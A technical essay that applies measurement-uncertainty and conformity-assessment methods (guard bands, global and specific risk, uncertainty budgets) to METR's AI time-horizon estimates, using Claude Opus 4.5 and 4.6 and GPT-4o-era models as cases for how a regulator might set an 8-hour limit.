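The measured horizons spread more widely than the true ones because they include measurement error. Their standard deviation is √(0.7² + 0.62²) = 0.935. The limit is 0.693/0.935 = 0.741 standard deviations above the median, so 22.93% of the AIs fail.

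To find how many break the limit and pass anyway, let z be an AI's distance from the median in standard deviations of 0.7. With φ(z) for the height of the standard bell curve, the double integral becomes

RC = ∫[z from 0.990 to ∞] φ(z) Φ((0.693 − 0.7z)/0.62) dz

Numerical integration gives 4.85%. The remaining AIs over the limit, 16.10% − 4.85% = 11.25%, fail correctly. Since 22.93% fail in total, the producer's risk is 22.93% − 11.25% = 11.68%. For 1,000 AIs the result is roughly:

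| True horizon | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours or less | 722 | 117 | 839 |
| Over 8 hours | 48 | 113 | 161 |
| Total | 770 | 230 | 1,000 |

About half of the AIs that fail the test are within the limit. About 6% of the AIs that pass are over the limit, and 30% of all the AIs over the limit pass.

If the median doubles to 8 hours, the limit is exactly in the middle of the population and the integral simplifies:

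RC = arctan(0.62/0.7)/(2π) = 0.725/6.283 = 11.5%

The producer's risk is also 11.5%, by symmetry. The consumer's risk has more than doubled although the rule and the test are the same.

A regulator could lower the acceptance limit A to reduce the consumer's risk to 2%. With a median of 4 hours, solving the integral for A gives about 5 hours 14 minutes. The next table compares this limit with simple acceptance and with a guard band of U, for both medians. All figures are shares of all AIs submitted.

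| Acceptance limit | Wrong passes, median 4 h | Wrong fails, median 4 h | Wrong passes, median 8 h | Wrong fails, median 8 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 h | 4.8% | 12% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 5 h 14 min | 2.0% | 25% | 4.5% | 22% |
| 2 h 20 min | 0.1% | 56% | 0.3% | 41% |

Opus 4.5, at 4 hours 49 minutes, passes the 2% rule when the median is 4 hours. When the median is 8 hours, keeping the risk at 2% requires an acceptance limit just under 4 hours. Opus 4.5 then fails with the same reading because of the other AIs in the population.

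The prior has a similar effect on Opus 4.5's specific risk. The population's spread of 0.7 is only slightly larger than the uncertainty of 0.62, so the reading gets 56% of the weight, compared with 90% for the resistors. With a median of 4 hours, the best estimate for Opus 4.5 moves down to 4 hours 26 minutes and its conformance probability rises from 79% to 90%. With a median of 8 hours, the best estimate moves up to about 6 hours and the probability falls to 73%. If this population is accepted as relevant, the prior information isn't meagre.

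### Whether global risk suits AI

OIML's procedure uses a sample of past output to represent future output, and assumes that the process is stable and free of drift. A resistor machine can meet this condition for months, but frontier AI development is meant to produce drift. At the recent doubling time of about 130 days, submissions could go from the 4-hour population to the 8-hour one before a regulator finished consulting on its rule. The next population is also hard to predict. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a re-analysis of METR's results, finds four statistical models that fit past horizons equally well but give very different forecasts.

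There are also few AIs to learn from. The dataset that Nguyen and Fithian analyse contains 26, going back to GPT-4, whose estimated horizon is 4 minutes. Because the dataset spans several years of progress, its overall spread is a poor guide to the AIs that developers would submit in any one year. It isn't a random sample either. METR warns against treating its published horizons as a complete record of the most capable models, and it tends to prioritise AIs when a measurement will inform an assessment of risk.

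Measurement error makes the spread even harder to estimate. If the 0.7 came from measured horizons with independent errors of 0.62, the true spread would be only √(0.7² − 0.62²), or 0.33. OIML's method adds the two variances instead, which would give 0.94. The choice makes no practical difference for resistors, because the meter used to characterise the machine had almost no error. For the AIs with a median of 4 hours, the share over the limit is under 2% if the variances are subtracted and 23% if they are added.

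A more basic objection is fairness. Resistors from one machine differ only by chance, but frontier AIs differ because their developers trained them differently. A developer could reasonably ask why its AI should fail because competitors have built more capable ones.

The case for global risk is that a regulator chooses a rule before it knows which AIs will arrive, and it has to defend the whole regime. It can't use the specific risk of one AI to estimate how many harmful releases or needless delays to expect. OIML calculates global risks from probability distributions, so the regulator doesn't need thousands of real AIs. It can do the calculation for several hypothetical populations.

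Such scenarios help in choosing a guard band. With a median time horizon of 4 hours, lowering the acceptance limit from 8 hours to 5 hours 14 minutes prevents about 2.8 wrong passes per 100 AIs and causes about 13 more wrong fails. That is worthwhile if a wrong pass is at least 4.5 times as bad as a wrong fail. With a median of 8 hours, the same change prevents 7 wrong passes and causes 10.5 more wrong fails, so it is worthwhile if a wrong pass is at least 1.5 times as bad. As time horizons grow, a guard band that looks excessive while most AIs are far below the limit can become reasonable a few months later.

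A regulator would have trouble checking whether its regime had kept the risk to the promised level, though. METR's log lists just over 20 AIs added in the 14 months to May 2026. If a regulator received 20 submissions a year, it should expect about one wrong pass at a global risk of 4.8% and about two at 11.5%, and chance variation would easily hide the difference. It would also struggle to recognise a wrong pass. OIML says this requires a second measurement with much smaller uncertainty, and no such test of horizons exists.

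The mistakes would also tend to cluster. METR gives different AIs largely the same tasks, so a set of tasks that happens to make horizons look short would do so for most of the year's submissions. The long-run average might still be 5%, but a regulator could see almost no wrong passes for two years and then many in the third.

Global risk is therefore better suited to designing the rule than to judging an AI. A regulator could use it to compare guard bands under several plausible populations, and repeat the comparison every few months. For the release decision, the regulator should use the specific risk and publish any prior used to calculate it. Otherwise a developer could receive a certificate showing a 2% risk for an AI that measured 5 hours 14 minutes, when the reading alone implies a one-in-four chance that the AI exceeds the limit.

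### Reading a bootstrap interval as a probability distribution

Calculating specific risk from a bootstrap requires a prior. The bootstrap approximates the distribution of readings for a given true value, h(m | x) in OIML's notation. The conformance probability depends on the distribution of true values for a given reading, and Bayes' theorem needs a prior to convert one into the other. Treating the bootstrap interval as a distribution for the true horizon amounts to using a flat prior, usually without saying so.

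A flat prior on a log scale makes a horizon between 10 and 20 hours and one between 40 and 80 hours equally likely. METR did not believe this about Opus 4.5, since it said that a horizon above 20 hours would surprise it. METR (2026) runs the bootstrap separately for each AI, so one AI's interval doesn't use the others' results. Nguyen and Fithian note that the fit doesn't use release dates either.

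Some of this information would improve the estimates. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's separate curves with a version in which all the AIs share one slope. The shared slope predicted held-out results better on 11 of 12 measures.

When the bootstrap distribution is lopsided, reading it directly as the distribution of the true horizon may also put the long tail on the wrong side. The redrawn samples for Opus 4.5 often gave horizons far above the estimate of 289 minutes. If METR's actual sample differs from the truth in the same way that the redrawn samples differ from the actual sample, the estimate is more likely to be much too high than much too low, and the long tail for the true horizon should be below 289 minutes.

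Statisticians can allow for this by reflecting the interval around the estimate. On the log scale, this turns the published interval of 109 to 1,225 minutes into 68 to 766 minutes. The part above the estimate is now the shorter one, so u falls from 0.74 to 0.50, and the probability that the true horizon is 8 hours or less rises from 75% to 85%. The reflected interval isn't clearly better, because it assumes that the error has the same shape whatever the true horizon is. That assumption is probably wrong, since METR has many more short tasks than long ones. But the ten-point difference comes entirely from how one interprets the interval.

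A Bayesian analysis would make its prior explicit and directly produce a distribution for the true horizon, but it would take more computing. METR (2026) reports already running about 300,000 logistic fits to reproduce its results, mostly for the bootstrap, and gives running time as one reason for not using a more sophisticated curve. The re-analysis that compared four growth models is Bayesian, but its author warns that its intervals are too narrow because it treats the human completion times as exactly known.

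## Claude Opus 4.6: what the uncertainty of an AI horizon should include

Every conformance probability so far uses METR's bootstrap interval as the full uncertainty of a time horizon. Metrologists would allow this only if METR had corrected every significant systematic error it knew of, as OIML assumes from the start, and the interval covered the remaining errors. Claude Opus 4.6 is the best AI for checking this, because METR re-estimated the model's horizon in more than a dozen ways in March 2026.

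The headline estimate for Opus 4.6 is 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, quotes David Rein of METR: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." On the natural-log scale, the interval gives a standard uncertainty of u = 0.64, and the probability that the true horizon is 8 hours or less is 26%. Under simple acceptance, Opus 4.6 fails the 8-hour limit because the estimate is above it. It would pass under some of METR's other analyses.

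### Definitions, corrections and mistakes

The joint committee's general guide to measurement uncertainty, JCGM (2008), begins with the definition of the measurand, the quantity to be measured. How completely one must define it depends on how accurately one needs to know it. For example, someone who needs the length of a steel bar about a metre long to the nearest micrometre has to specify the temperature and pressure, because steel expands as it warms, but can leave both out if the nearest millimetre is enough.

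"Software tasks" is a good enough definition for following AI progress over several years, in which horizons grew from seconds to hours, but not for deciding whether one AI's horizon is above or below 8 hours. METR came close to saying this when it changed its task collection in January. It reported that the update showed the importance of defining the task distribution, and that it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks (METR, 2026).

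Once the quantity is defined, JCGM treats errors according to what can be done about them. More observations reduce random effects, and what remains goes into the standard uncertainty. If a known effect pushes the result in one direction, the laboratory corrects for it and includes only the uncertainty of the correction. The laboratory has to find and correct mistakes in recording or analysing data, because measures of uncertainty "are not intended to account for such mistakes".

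### The penalty in the fitting program

The penalty that METR corrected in March 2026 was one such mistake. It was proportional to β², so it pulled every slope towards zero. For a strong AI, the shallower curve crossed 50% at a longer task length, which made the estimated horizon too long, while the estimates for weak AIs tended to be too short.

METR fixed this by making the penalty ten thousand times weaker, which in practice removes it. METR's Joel Becker recalled in an interview with Lee that the original estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 14.5 hours, so the correction lowered the estimate by about 17%, close to the maximum of 20% for recent AIs.

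The bootstrap could not have revealed the problem, because the program applied the same penalty every time it refitted the curve. METR added Opus 4.6 to its chart on 20 February and made the correction on 3 March. A regulator that ruled on the AI in those eleven days would have relied on a wrong figure whose interval did not account for the error.

### The shape of the success curve

The correction didn't fix a weakness of the logistic curve. The curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but AIs occasionally fail tasks that should be trivial. These failures make the fitted slope shallower, which moves the 50% point at much longer task lengths.

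In a demonstration, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every run of every task shorter than 15 minutes. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

These figures imply that the slope rose from about 0.6 to about 0.9. On one-minute tasks, the shallower curve predicts that Opus 4.6 fails about 1 in 50 attempts, and the steeper curve predicts about 1 in 300. A handful of careless failures on easy tasks is enough to rule out the steeper curve, and the long tasks provide no strong evidence for it because the collection has none over 30 hours.

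METR tried eleven other ways of fitting the data. One caps the chance of success at 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Others use curves with thicker tails, or minimise squared errors, which makes the fit less sensitive to probabilities near 0 and 1. Some, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length, assume no particular formula. For recent AIs, the reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35%. Opus 4.6 was the most sensitive to the choice of method because its horizon is closest to the length of the longest tasks. A 35% reduction would put its horizon at about 7 hours 47 minutes.

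That is the bottom of the range, and a regulator would need a reason to choose it. METR compared the curves by leaving out one task family at a time and predicting the AI's results on it. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all AIs predicted best, and Nguyen and Fithian also found that it predicts better than separate slopes. With that curve, METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 21 minutes for Opus 4.6, so the AI still fails by 21 minutes under the alternative with the best evidence. The more flexible curves that Nguyen and Fithian propose nearly coincide with the shared-slope curve for the strongest AIs, so they probably would not settle the matter either.

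A limit on the 80% horizon wouldn't avoid the problem. The alternative curves raise that figure by up to 100%.

### Public and private tasks

METR or its partners have published 34 of METR's 228 tasks, about 15%, with a request that developers not train on them. An AI that had seen the solutions would get a horizon that was too long. To check for this, METR recalculated the horizons from the private tasks alone. Most 50% horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but the estimate for Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes.

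Almost all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public machine-learning research tasks. On four of them, the success rate rose from 0% to 100%, 25% to 100%, 25% to 86% and 50% to 100% between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

If Opus 4.6 had learned the solutions in training, its results on these tasks would bias the estimate, and METR should remove them. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. The RE-Bench tasks are optimisation tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does unusually well on others of that type. METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can matter. Becker similarly told Lee that adding or removing one task could have moved the 14.5-hour estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours.

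The evidence therefore favours real skill. If the skill is real, the private-task figure measures the horizon on a collection with less optimisation work, which is a slightly different quantity from the headline figure and not a correction to it. A regulator could still reasonably insist on private tasks, since it can't check a developer's training data and shouldn't have to take the developer's word. But that would be a choice of measurand, and the regulator should make it before knowing whom each figure would help.

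### Errors in the human times

The task lengths on the horizontal axis of METR's curve are also measurements. To estimate their accuracy, METR compared the times of different people who had completed the same task. It assumed that each person's time equals the true length multiplied by a random factor, and found that about 80% of single attempts are within a factor of 3 of the true length. For tasks that had both an expert's estimate and successful human attempts, it treated the attempt times as the true lengths and found that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of 4 of them.

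On the log scale these errors have standard deviations of 0.78 and 1.05. Averaging the times of four people who completed a task reduces the standard deviation to about 0.39. Most of the long tasks don't benefit from this, because METR had to rely on estimates for them. The estimates may be worse than METR's analysis suggests. In a comment on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistician who works with METR recalled hearing that only 60% of estimates for some tasks were within a factor of 3. With a standard deviation of 1.05, 70% would be within that range.

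Random errors in the task lengths can bias the time horizons. The tasks with the longest recorded lengths are disproportionately ones that METR overestimated, just as the resistor with an extreme reading was probably less extreme than it looked. Suppose that true task lengths centre on 1 hour with a standard deviation of 2 on the log scale. The best guess for a task that an expert puts at 16 hours would then be just under 9 hours. An AI that succeeds at such tasks is credited with completing longer tasks than it did, which lengthens its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon tends to come out too short, because it is affected more by tasks whose lengths METR underestimated.

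In its crudest check, METR counted every task over 8 hours as exactly 8 hours. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent AIs by 10% to 15%, but some stayed above 8 hours. METR concluded that the long horizons weren't due to wild overestimates of the length of a few long tasks.

Some of the disagreement about human times comes from different conventions rather than error. If METR used the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean, its average times would be about 25% higher. METR also ignores failed attempts, partly because people often gave up for irrelevant reasons, and counting them would raise the times further. Top engineers would be faster than the professionals METR hires, and so would people who already knew the project. Each convention gives a legitimate horizon, but relative to different people or a different average, so a law would have to specify which one applies.

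### Correcting for noise by adding more of it

Nobody can remove the errors from the human times, but anyone can add more and watch what happens. METR used a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate", which works as follows:

1. Estimate how much error the task lengths already contain. METR used the standard deviations above, with 0.78 divided by the square root of the number of successful attempts. It left the shortest tasks alone, because it had timed them differently and they make almost no difference.
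2. Multiply each length by a random factor, so that the extra error has λ times the variance of the existing error. When λ is 1, the altered data contain twice the original error variance.
3. Create 200 altered datasets for each value of λ and fit the success curve to each one.
4. Fit a trend to the resulting horizons, and extend it back to λ = −1, where the error variance would be zero.

METR assumed an exponential trend:

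h(λ) = h(0) × e^(bλ)

Here h(0) is the horizon from the unaltered data. For Opus 4.6, b is about 0.45, so doubling the error variance lengthens the horizon by 56% on average. Setting λ to −1 gives the corrected horizon:

11 h 59 min × e^(−0.45) = 7 h 38 min

The 36% correction is very uncertain. At λ = 1, the middle 95% of the simulated results ranged from no change to a 150% increase, so the errors already in the data could have had an effect anywhere in that range. Dividing the headline estimate by 1 and by 2.5 gives corrected horizons from 11 hours 59 minutes down to 4 hours 48 minutes, which matches METR's statement that it can't rule out a reduction of 0% to 60%.

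SIMEX also extrapolates to less than zero added error, where no data can exist. The trend might not be exponential there, and the errors might not be independent. If the experts who estimated the long tasks all tended to guess high, SIMEX would not correct for this, because it only adds errors in random directions.

This had little effect on the horizon trend until recently. SIMEX barely changed the 50% horizons of AIs before Opus 4.5, and METR had found earlier that adding random errors to the human times had minimal effect on its results. The bias grows when an AI succeeds at tasks that are among the longest in the collection, and Opus 4.6 was the first to do so.

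### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list the sources of error in a table called an uncertainty budget. For a horizon, the entries should be on the log scale or expressed as factors. In chemistry, Eurachem's *Measurement uncertainty arising from sampling* (2019) uses an "uncertainty factor" when errors follow a bell curve on a log scale, and explains how to include it in a budget.

The budget below uses METR's results for Opus 4.6. A shift of −0.45 means that the correction multiplies the horizon by e^(−0.45), or 0.64.

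| Component | How to treat it | Shift (natural log) | Standard uncertainty | In the bootstrap interval? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which tasks and runs METR had | Random effect | none | 0.64 | Yes |
| Errors in human times | Correctable bias | −0.45 | 0.23 | Scatter partly, bias no |
| Shape of the success curve | Correctable bias | 0 to −0.43 | 0.12 | No |
| Penalty in the fitting program | Mistake | −0.19, already applied | none | No |
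| Public tasks included or excluded | Defines the measurand | −0.51 if excluded | none | Partly |
| Type of average for human times | Defines the measurand | about +0.2 if arithmetic | none | No |
| Whose time counts | Defines the measurand | unknown | none | No |

The 0.23 comes from treating METR's range for the noise correction as a 95% interval. For the curve, only the two ends of a range are known. In such cases JCGM treats every value between them as equally likely, so the standard uncertainty is the width of the range divided by √12. Neither figure is precise, but JCGM accepts components based on judgement instead of repeated observations, and says they can be as reliable as statistical ones, especially when the observations are few.

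The bootstrap interval includes some of the scatter from human times because each redrawn task has its own timing error. It includes some of the effect of the public tasks because some redrawn samples contain few of them. It can't show the bias in either direction, since every redrawn sample has the same kinds of error as the original.

If the uncertainties in the first three rows were independent, they would combine as

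u = √(0.64² + 0.23² + 0.12²) = 0.69

This is only slightly more than the 0.64 from the bootstrap alone, so the interval is about as wide as it should be. Its more serious fault is that it's probably centred too high.

### Components that overlap

The shifts in the budget can't all be applied one after another, because they overlap. JCGM warns that sources of uncertainty aren't necessarily independent. Taken separately, the shared slope lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 by about 30%, the noise correction by 36%, and the removal of public tasks by 40%. If these effects were independent, together they would reduce the horizon to about 3 hours 10 minutes, but METR calculated it with all three changes and got 5 hours 36 minutes.

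The corrections for slope and noise overlap the most. The noise correction shortens the horizon by 36% when each AI has its own slope, but by only 6% when all the AIs share one. Errors in the task lengths seem to lengthen the horizon mainly by flattening the AI's own curve, which a shared slope largely prevents. Applying both corrections in full would therefore remove much of the same bias twice.

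After the noise correction, the choice of curve has little effect on the horizon. On the full task collection, the four curves that METR could correct give horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes. METR could not correct a fifth method, which fits the data locally, because the altered data sometimes produced a curve that never fell to 50%.

It would be equally wrong to treat every shift as another random error and add its square to the total. The largest shifts in the budget would then raise u to about 1.0 and widen the 95% interval to 1.5–94 hours. The estimate would stay at 12 hours, even though most of the known effects lower it. This method would also treat a choice of definition as a lack of knowledge.

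The sound method is a single bootstrap in which each round redraws the tasks, varies their lengths, fits the chosen curve and applies the noise correction. METR has computed only single values for the corrected horizons, because repeating the simulations for each bootstrap sample would take far more computing. It hopes to model the human times directly in a Bayesian analysis.

### One AI, two verdicts

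The next table applies simple acceptance at 8 hours to each analysis of Opus 4.6. All the probabilities use u = 0.64, although the private tasks alone would probably give a wider spread.

| Analysis | 50% horizon | Verdict | Probability that the true horizon is 8 hours or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit, with the mistake | about 14 h 30 min | Fail | 18% |
| Headline estimate | 11 h 59 min | Fail | 26% |
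| Shared slope | about 8 h 21 min | Fail | 47% |
| Lowest alternative curve | about 7 h 47 min | Pass | 52% |
| Noise correction | 7 h 38 min | Pass | 53% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | Pass | 57% |
| Private tasks and noise correction | 5 h 20 min | Pass | 74% |

A developer's lawyer could defend any analysis in which the AI passes, and a regulator's lawyer could defend the headline estimate or the shared slope, although all of these analyses use the same runs of the same AI.

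Other rules are less sensitive to the choice. With a guard band of U, an AI whose horizon is as uncertain as this one's would pass outright only if the horizon measured below 2 hours 13 minutes, and fail outright only if it measured above 29 hours. No analysis in the table comes near either figure. In every row, Opus 4.6 would be rejected under guarded acceptance and accepted under guarded rejection. Only the label in the four-way statement would change, from "conditional fail" to "conditional pass". A guard band also moves the outright pass to shorter horizons, where METR's alternative analyses agree much better.

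The factor-of-two ceiling on uncertainty would have prevented a verdict, since U for Opus 4.6 is a factor of 3.6. But a larger test could make the disagreement worse. If METR had ten times as many tasks of the same mix, u would fall to about 0.2, and the test would easily meet the ceiling. The headline estimate would then give Opus 4.6 a 2% probability of conforming, while the noise-corrected estimate would give it 59%. More tasks of the same kind would reduce the random error but not the bias. Longer tasks with good human timings would reduce both.

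### Whether staying inside the interval is enough

METR concludes from its analysis that reasonable choices of method mostly leave the estimates inside the published confidence intervals. It considers the choice of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis.

The evidence supports the second claim well. The bootstrap component is by far the largest in the uncertainty budget, and the biggest change from any of METR's checks, the 40% drop on private tasks, also came from changing the tasks.

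The first claim is also true, and it is reassuring for METR's main purpose, because METR has always cared more about how fast horizons grow than about the exact figure for one AI. At the recent doubling time of 129 days, the difference between 11 hours 59 minutes and 7 hours 38 minutes is about twelve weeks of progress, which hardly affects a trend that covers several years.

For a legal limit, though, staying inside the interval is a very weak test. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours and includes the limit, so two analyses can both fall inside it and give opposite verdicts. Most of the alternatives also lower the headline estimate, which suggests a bias, and a metrologist would want that corrected before anyone calculated a conformance probability. If the alternatives were scattered evenly around the estimate, a regulator could treat them as part of the random error.

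If the regulator wants a margin, it should set one openly and use the best available estimate. Leaving a bias of 36% uncorrected would make a wrong pass less likely, but it would act as a guard band that nobody chose, and it would apply unevenly, because the bias is close to zero for AIs with shorter horizons. The best argument against correcting is that the correction is so uncertain. METR warns readers not to rely too heavily on its noise-corrected figures, and a law that depended on them would depend on an extrapolation.

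### What to settle before the test

Fixing a guard band in advance, as ISO/IEC 17025 expects, would not have settled the verdict on Opus 4.6. For horizons, the decision rule also has to fix the analysis, including at least the list of tasks, how to treat public tasks, the recorded human time for each task, the curve to fit, and any correction for noise.

A shared slope is the best candidate for the curve, because it predicts most accurately and is much less sensitive to errors in the human times. It also suits a legal limit much better, because when the slope is fixed, an extra success can only lengthen the horizon. With a separate slope for each AI, a developer could bring its model below the limit by making it more reliable on trivial tasks, as METR's experiment with the short tasks shows.

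The regulator would have to fix the slope at a number based on earlier AIs. If it re-estimated the slope each year from all the AIs tested that year, one developer's result would depend on its competitors' models.

A simpler approach is to let the procedure define the quantity. Chemists define "extractable cadmium" this way, as the amount that a specified procedure extracts from a sample. The law could likewise define the horizon as the figure that a specified program produces from specified tasks. Arguments about the true horizon would then not affect a verdict, but they would still matter when the legislature chose the limit, because "8 hours" would no longer mean exactly 8 hours of human work.

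This definition would last only as long as the task collection. New tasks change the relation between the program's output and the work it's meant to represent, and METR needs new tasks to keep up with better AIs. The regulator would have to test some AIs on both the old and new collections and adjust the limit before switching.

Mistakes need a separate provision. If a frozen program turned out to contain an error like METR's penalty, keeping it would be hard to justify, but a developer could try to present any unfavourable choice as an error. Errors and deliberate choices can look alike. METR mistakenly pulled each slope towards zero, but when it tried pulling the slopes towards their average instead, stronger pulls kept improving its predictions. To identify errors, a regulator could check whether the program matched its published description. METR's didn't, so the regulator would correct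 it and recalculate every affected verdict, including those that had favoured the developer. An improvement to the published method would apply only to AIs tested afterwards.

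## GPT-4o and five similar AIs: guard bands on an uneven scale

Every guard band applied to horizons so far has been a factor, as in the rule "pass only below half the limit". Such a rule gives the same protection at every limit only if halving a horizon always means the same loss of ability. METR assumes it does by fitting a curve in which each doubling of task length adds the same difficulty, whether from 1 minute to 2 or from 8 hours to 16. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by refitting METR's results with curves that can bend. They found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AIs than shorter ones.

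### Two models in which difficulty can level off

Nguyen and Fithian's definition of the 50% horizon extends to any success rate q, as the inverse of the success curve p(t):

horizon at q = p⁻¹(q)

If the curve is nearly level where it crosses q, a small error in the success rate moves the horizon a long way.

Their baseline is the shared-slope logistic curve. It makes the log odds of success, log(p/(1 − p)), a straight line in the logarithm of task length:

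log odds = α − β log₂ t

Here α is the AI's ability and β is the shared slope. The first new model replaces log₂ t with a function f that can bend:

log odds = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function is a monotone spline, a smooth curve made of polynomial pieces that can level off but never falls. All the AIs share one f, so it describes how a task's difficulty for AIs in general depends on human time. METR had also tried splines, but fitted a separate one to each AI. Nguyen and Fithian think this is why METR's splines did no better than the straight line.

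The second model comes from item-response theory, which examiners use to estimate students' abilities and questions' difficulties together. A task's difficulty is the sum of f of its length, an amount shared with the rest of its family, and an amount specific to the task. Two one-hour tasks can therefore differ in difficulty, and related tasks tend to be hard or easy together. Another parameter, ρ, allows for correlation between an AI's repeated runs on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian get the success curve by averaging over the possible difficulties of a new task of length t.

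### The flat region between 2 and 30 minutes

In the second model, difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time, except in the flat region. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

The flat region matters most for six AIs with METR horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. One is GPT-4o, and the others, judging by METR's figures, appear to be two early versions of GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The new models change these AIs' horizons substantially and move some of the horizons outside METR's 95% intervals, which were already wide. In one of its January 2026 comparisons, METR gave GPT-4o a horizon of 5 minutes, with an interval from 3 to 10.

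Nobody has established why the region is flat. The cause may be something about AIs or how METR assembled its tasks. METR reports that 66 of the 228 tasks come from a separate set of very short tasks that it timed differently, so the flat region could partly result from combining two sets. In that case, new tasks could move or remove it.

In another re-analysis, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) found much less of a bend. Moss also fitted an item-response model, but with a straight line for difficulty, and judged the line adequate because the remaining errors showed little curvature, though they were widely scattered. The two findings are partly compatible, since a flat stretch of four doublings is easy to miss in a wide scatter over a range of about 17. Nguyen and Fithian's evidence is stronger on this point because they fitted both shapes and compared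 their predictions.

### How clear the improvement is

For this comparison, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four groups and predicted the results in the fifth. They scored the predictions in four ways. Two scores measure the predicted probabilities in general, and the other two test the horizons, one at success rates near 50% and one near 80%. The 50% score penalises a horizon for each failure on a shorter task and each success on a longer one. Each score has three versions, which weight tasks equally, weight families equally, or compromise between the two, making twelve in all.

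Both new models have better point estimates than the baseline on all twelve scores. The scores aren't independent, because they all use the same predictions and runs. Better point estimates also don't make each of the twelve differences statistically significant, and Nguyen and Fithian don't claim that they do. For most individual AIs, the 95% interval for the second model's advantage includes zero. The evidence comes from pooling the AIs, and much of the gain comes from those with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes.

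The baseline does worse than METR's original method on only one score, the test of 50% horizons with equal weight for each task. A regulator who cared only about that score would have a small reason to keep separate slopes.

The case for a bend is therefore good for the GPT-4 generation as a group but weak for any single AI. The bend has little effect on the estimates for the strongest AIs.

### Repeated runs and false precision

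The second model includes the parameter ρ because 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, whereas independent runs would have given about 60%. The discrepancy is largest on tasks near an AI's horizon. Six independent runs, each with a 50% chance of success, would all agree only 2 × 0.5⁶ ≈ 3% of the time, but METR reports that GPT-5 either always succeeded or always failed on about two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

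If the success probabilities on those tasks follow a beta distribution, the type Nguyen and Fithian use, that pattern over six runs per task implies a correlation of about 0.7 between two runs on the same task. Part of this correlation arises because some tasks are harder than others for every AI. In the second model, task difficulty accounts for that part, and ρ covers the rest.

With n runs per task, the correlation multiplies the variance of the average success rate by

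1 + (n − 1) × correlation = 1 + 5 × 0.7 = 4.5

Six runs then provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Treating all six as independent would make the calculated uncertainty too small by a factor of √4.5, or about 2.1.

A laboratory that made this mistake might report u = 0.30 on the natural-log scale instead of the correct 0.64. With a guard band of U, its acceptance limit for the 8-hour rule would be 4 hours 23 minutes rather than 2 hours 14 minutes. An AI that barely passed would have a 17% chance of exceeding 8 hours, although the certificate would put the chance at 2.3%.

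METR's published intervals avoid this error because its bootstrap resamples families and tasks before it resamples runs. Nguyen and Fithian's score comparisons also avoid it, by treating each family as one unit. But the error bars in their plots of fitted curves against observed success rates are too narrow, because they treat runs as independent. One of METR's alternative curves allowed for correlated runs, but it set the correlation at 0.1, which would make only about 9% of run sets unanimous on tasks with a 50% chance of success.

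### What "half the limit" protects against

A simplified scale shows how a flat region affects a guard band. Suppose difficulty rises by one step with each doubling of task length, except between 2 and 32 minutes, where each doubling adds only a quarter of a step. The quarter is invented, since Nguyen and Fithian describe the region only as "nearly flat". Suppose also that a test measures every AI's ability with a standard uncertainty of half a step.

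An error of half a step changes the horizon by a factor of 1.4 outside the flat region and by a factor of 4 inside it. The table applies the rule "pass only below half the limit" to four limits.

| Limit | Half the limit | Guard band in ability | Risk of a wrong pass at that reading | Acceptance limit for a 2.3% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 min | 30 s | 1 step | 2.3% | 30 s |
| 16 min | 8 min | 0.25 step | 31% | 1 min 41 s |
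| 1 h | 30 min | 0.93 step | 3.1% | 25 min |
| 8 h | 4 h | 1 step | 2.3% | 4 h |

The same rule is about 13 times as risky at 16 minutes as at 8 hours. To get equal protection at 16 minutes, the regulator would have to divide the limit by almost 10.

An 8-hour limit is far enough from the flat region for a factor to work. With a guard band of U, the acceptance limit for Claude Opus 4.5 is 2 hours 20 minutes, which is in the part of the scale where difficulty rises steadily. Only the most extreme rule on ILAC's list puts the acceptance limit, 12 minutes, in the flat region.

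Limits for other kinds of work could fall at worse points on the scale. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, so a limit equivalent to 8 hours would be between 5 and 12 minutes. It is unknown whether difficulty is flat in that range for computer-use tasks, so a regulator would need to fit a separate curve before choosing a factor.

### Setting the guard band in ability

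The regulator could instead set the guard band on the ability scale and convert the result to hours. If f converts task length to difficulty and w is the guard band in units of difficulty, the acceptance limit is

A = f⁻¹(f(T) − w)

When f is the natural logarithm, this reduces to T/e^w, the factor used so far. When f bends, the formula gives acceptance limits like those in the last column of the table.

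METR's published horizons are already close to an ability scale. Nguyen and Fithian rescaled the abilities from their second model to match METR's horizons for the leading AIs, and the fit had an R² of 0.996. The abilities matched METR's figures more closely than the second model's own horizons did. If the leading AIs' horizons have a standard deviation of, say, three doublings, an R² of 0.996 means that METR's horizons typically differ from the fit by only about 14%.

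This is probably because METR's straight line uses an AI's results on every task, and the flat region covers only part of the range. The line therefore ranks and spaces the AIs well but gives the wrong number of minutes for those in the flat region. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if difficulty does not follow a straight line, the resulting figure shouldn't be called a time horizon, although it is still a useful measure of ability.

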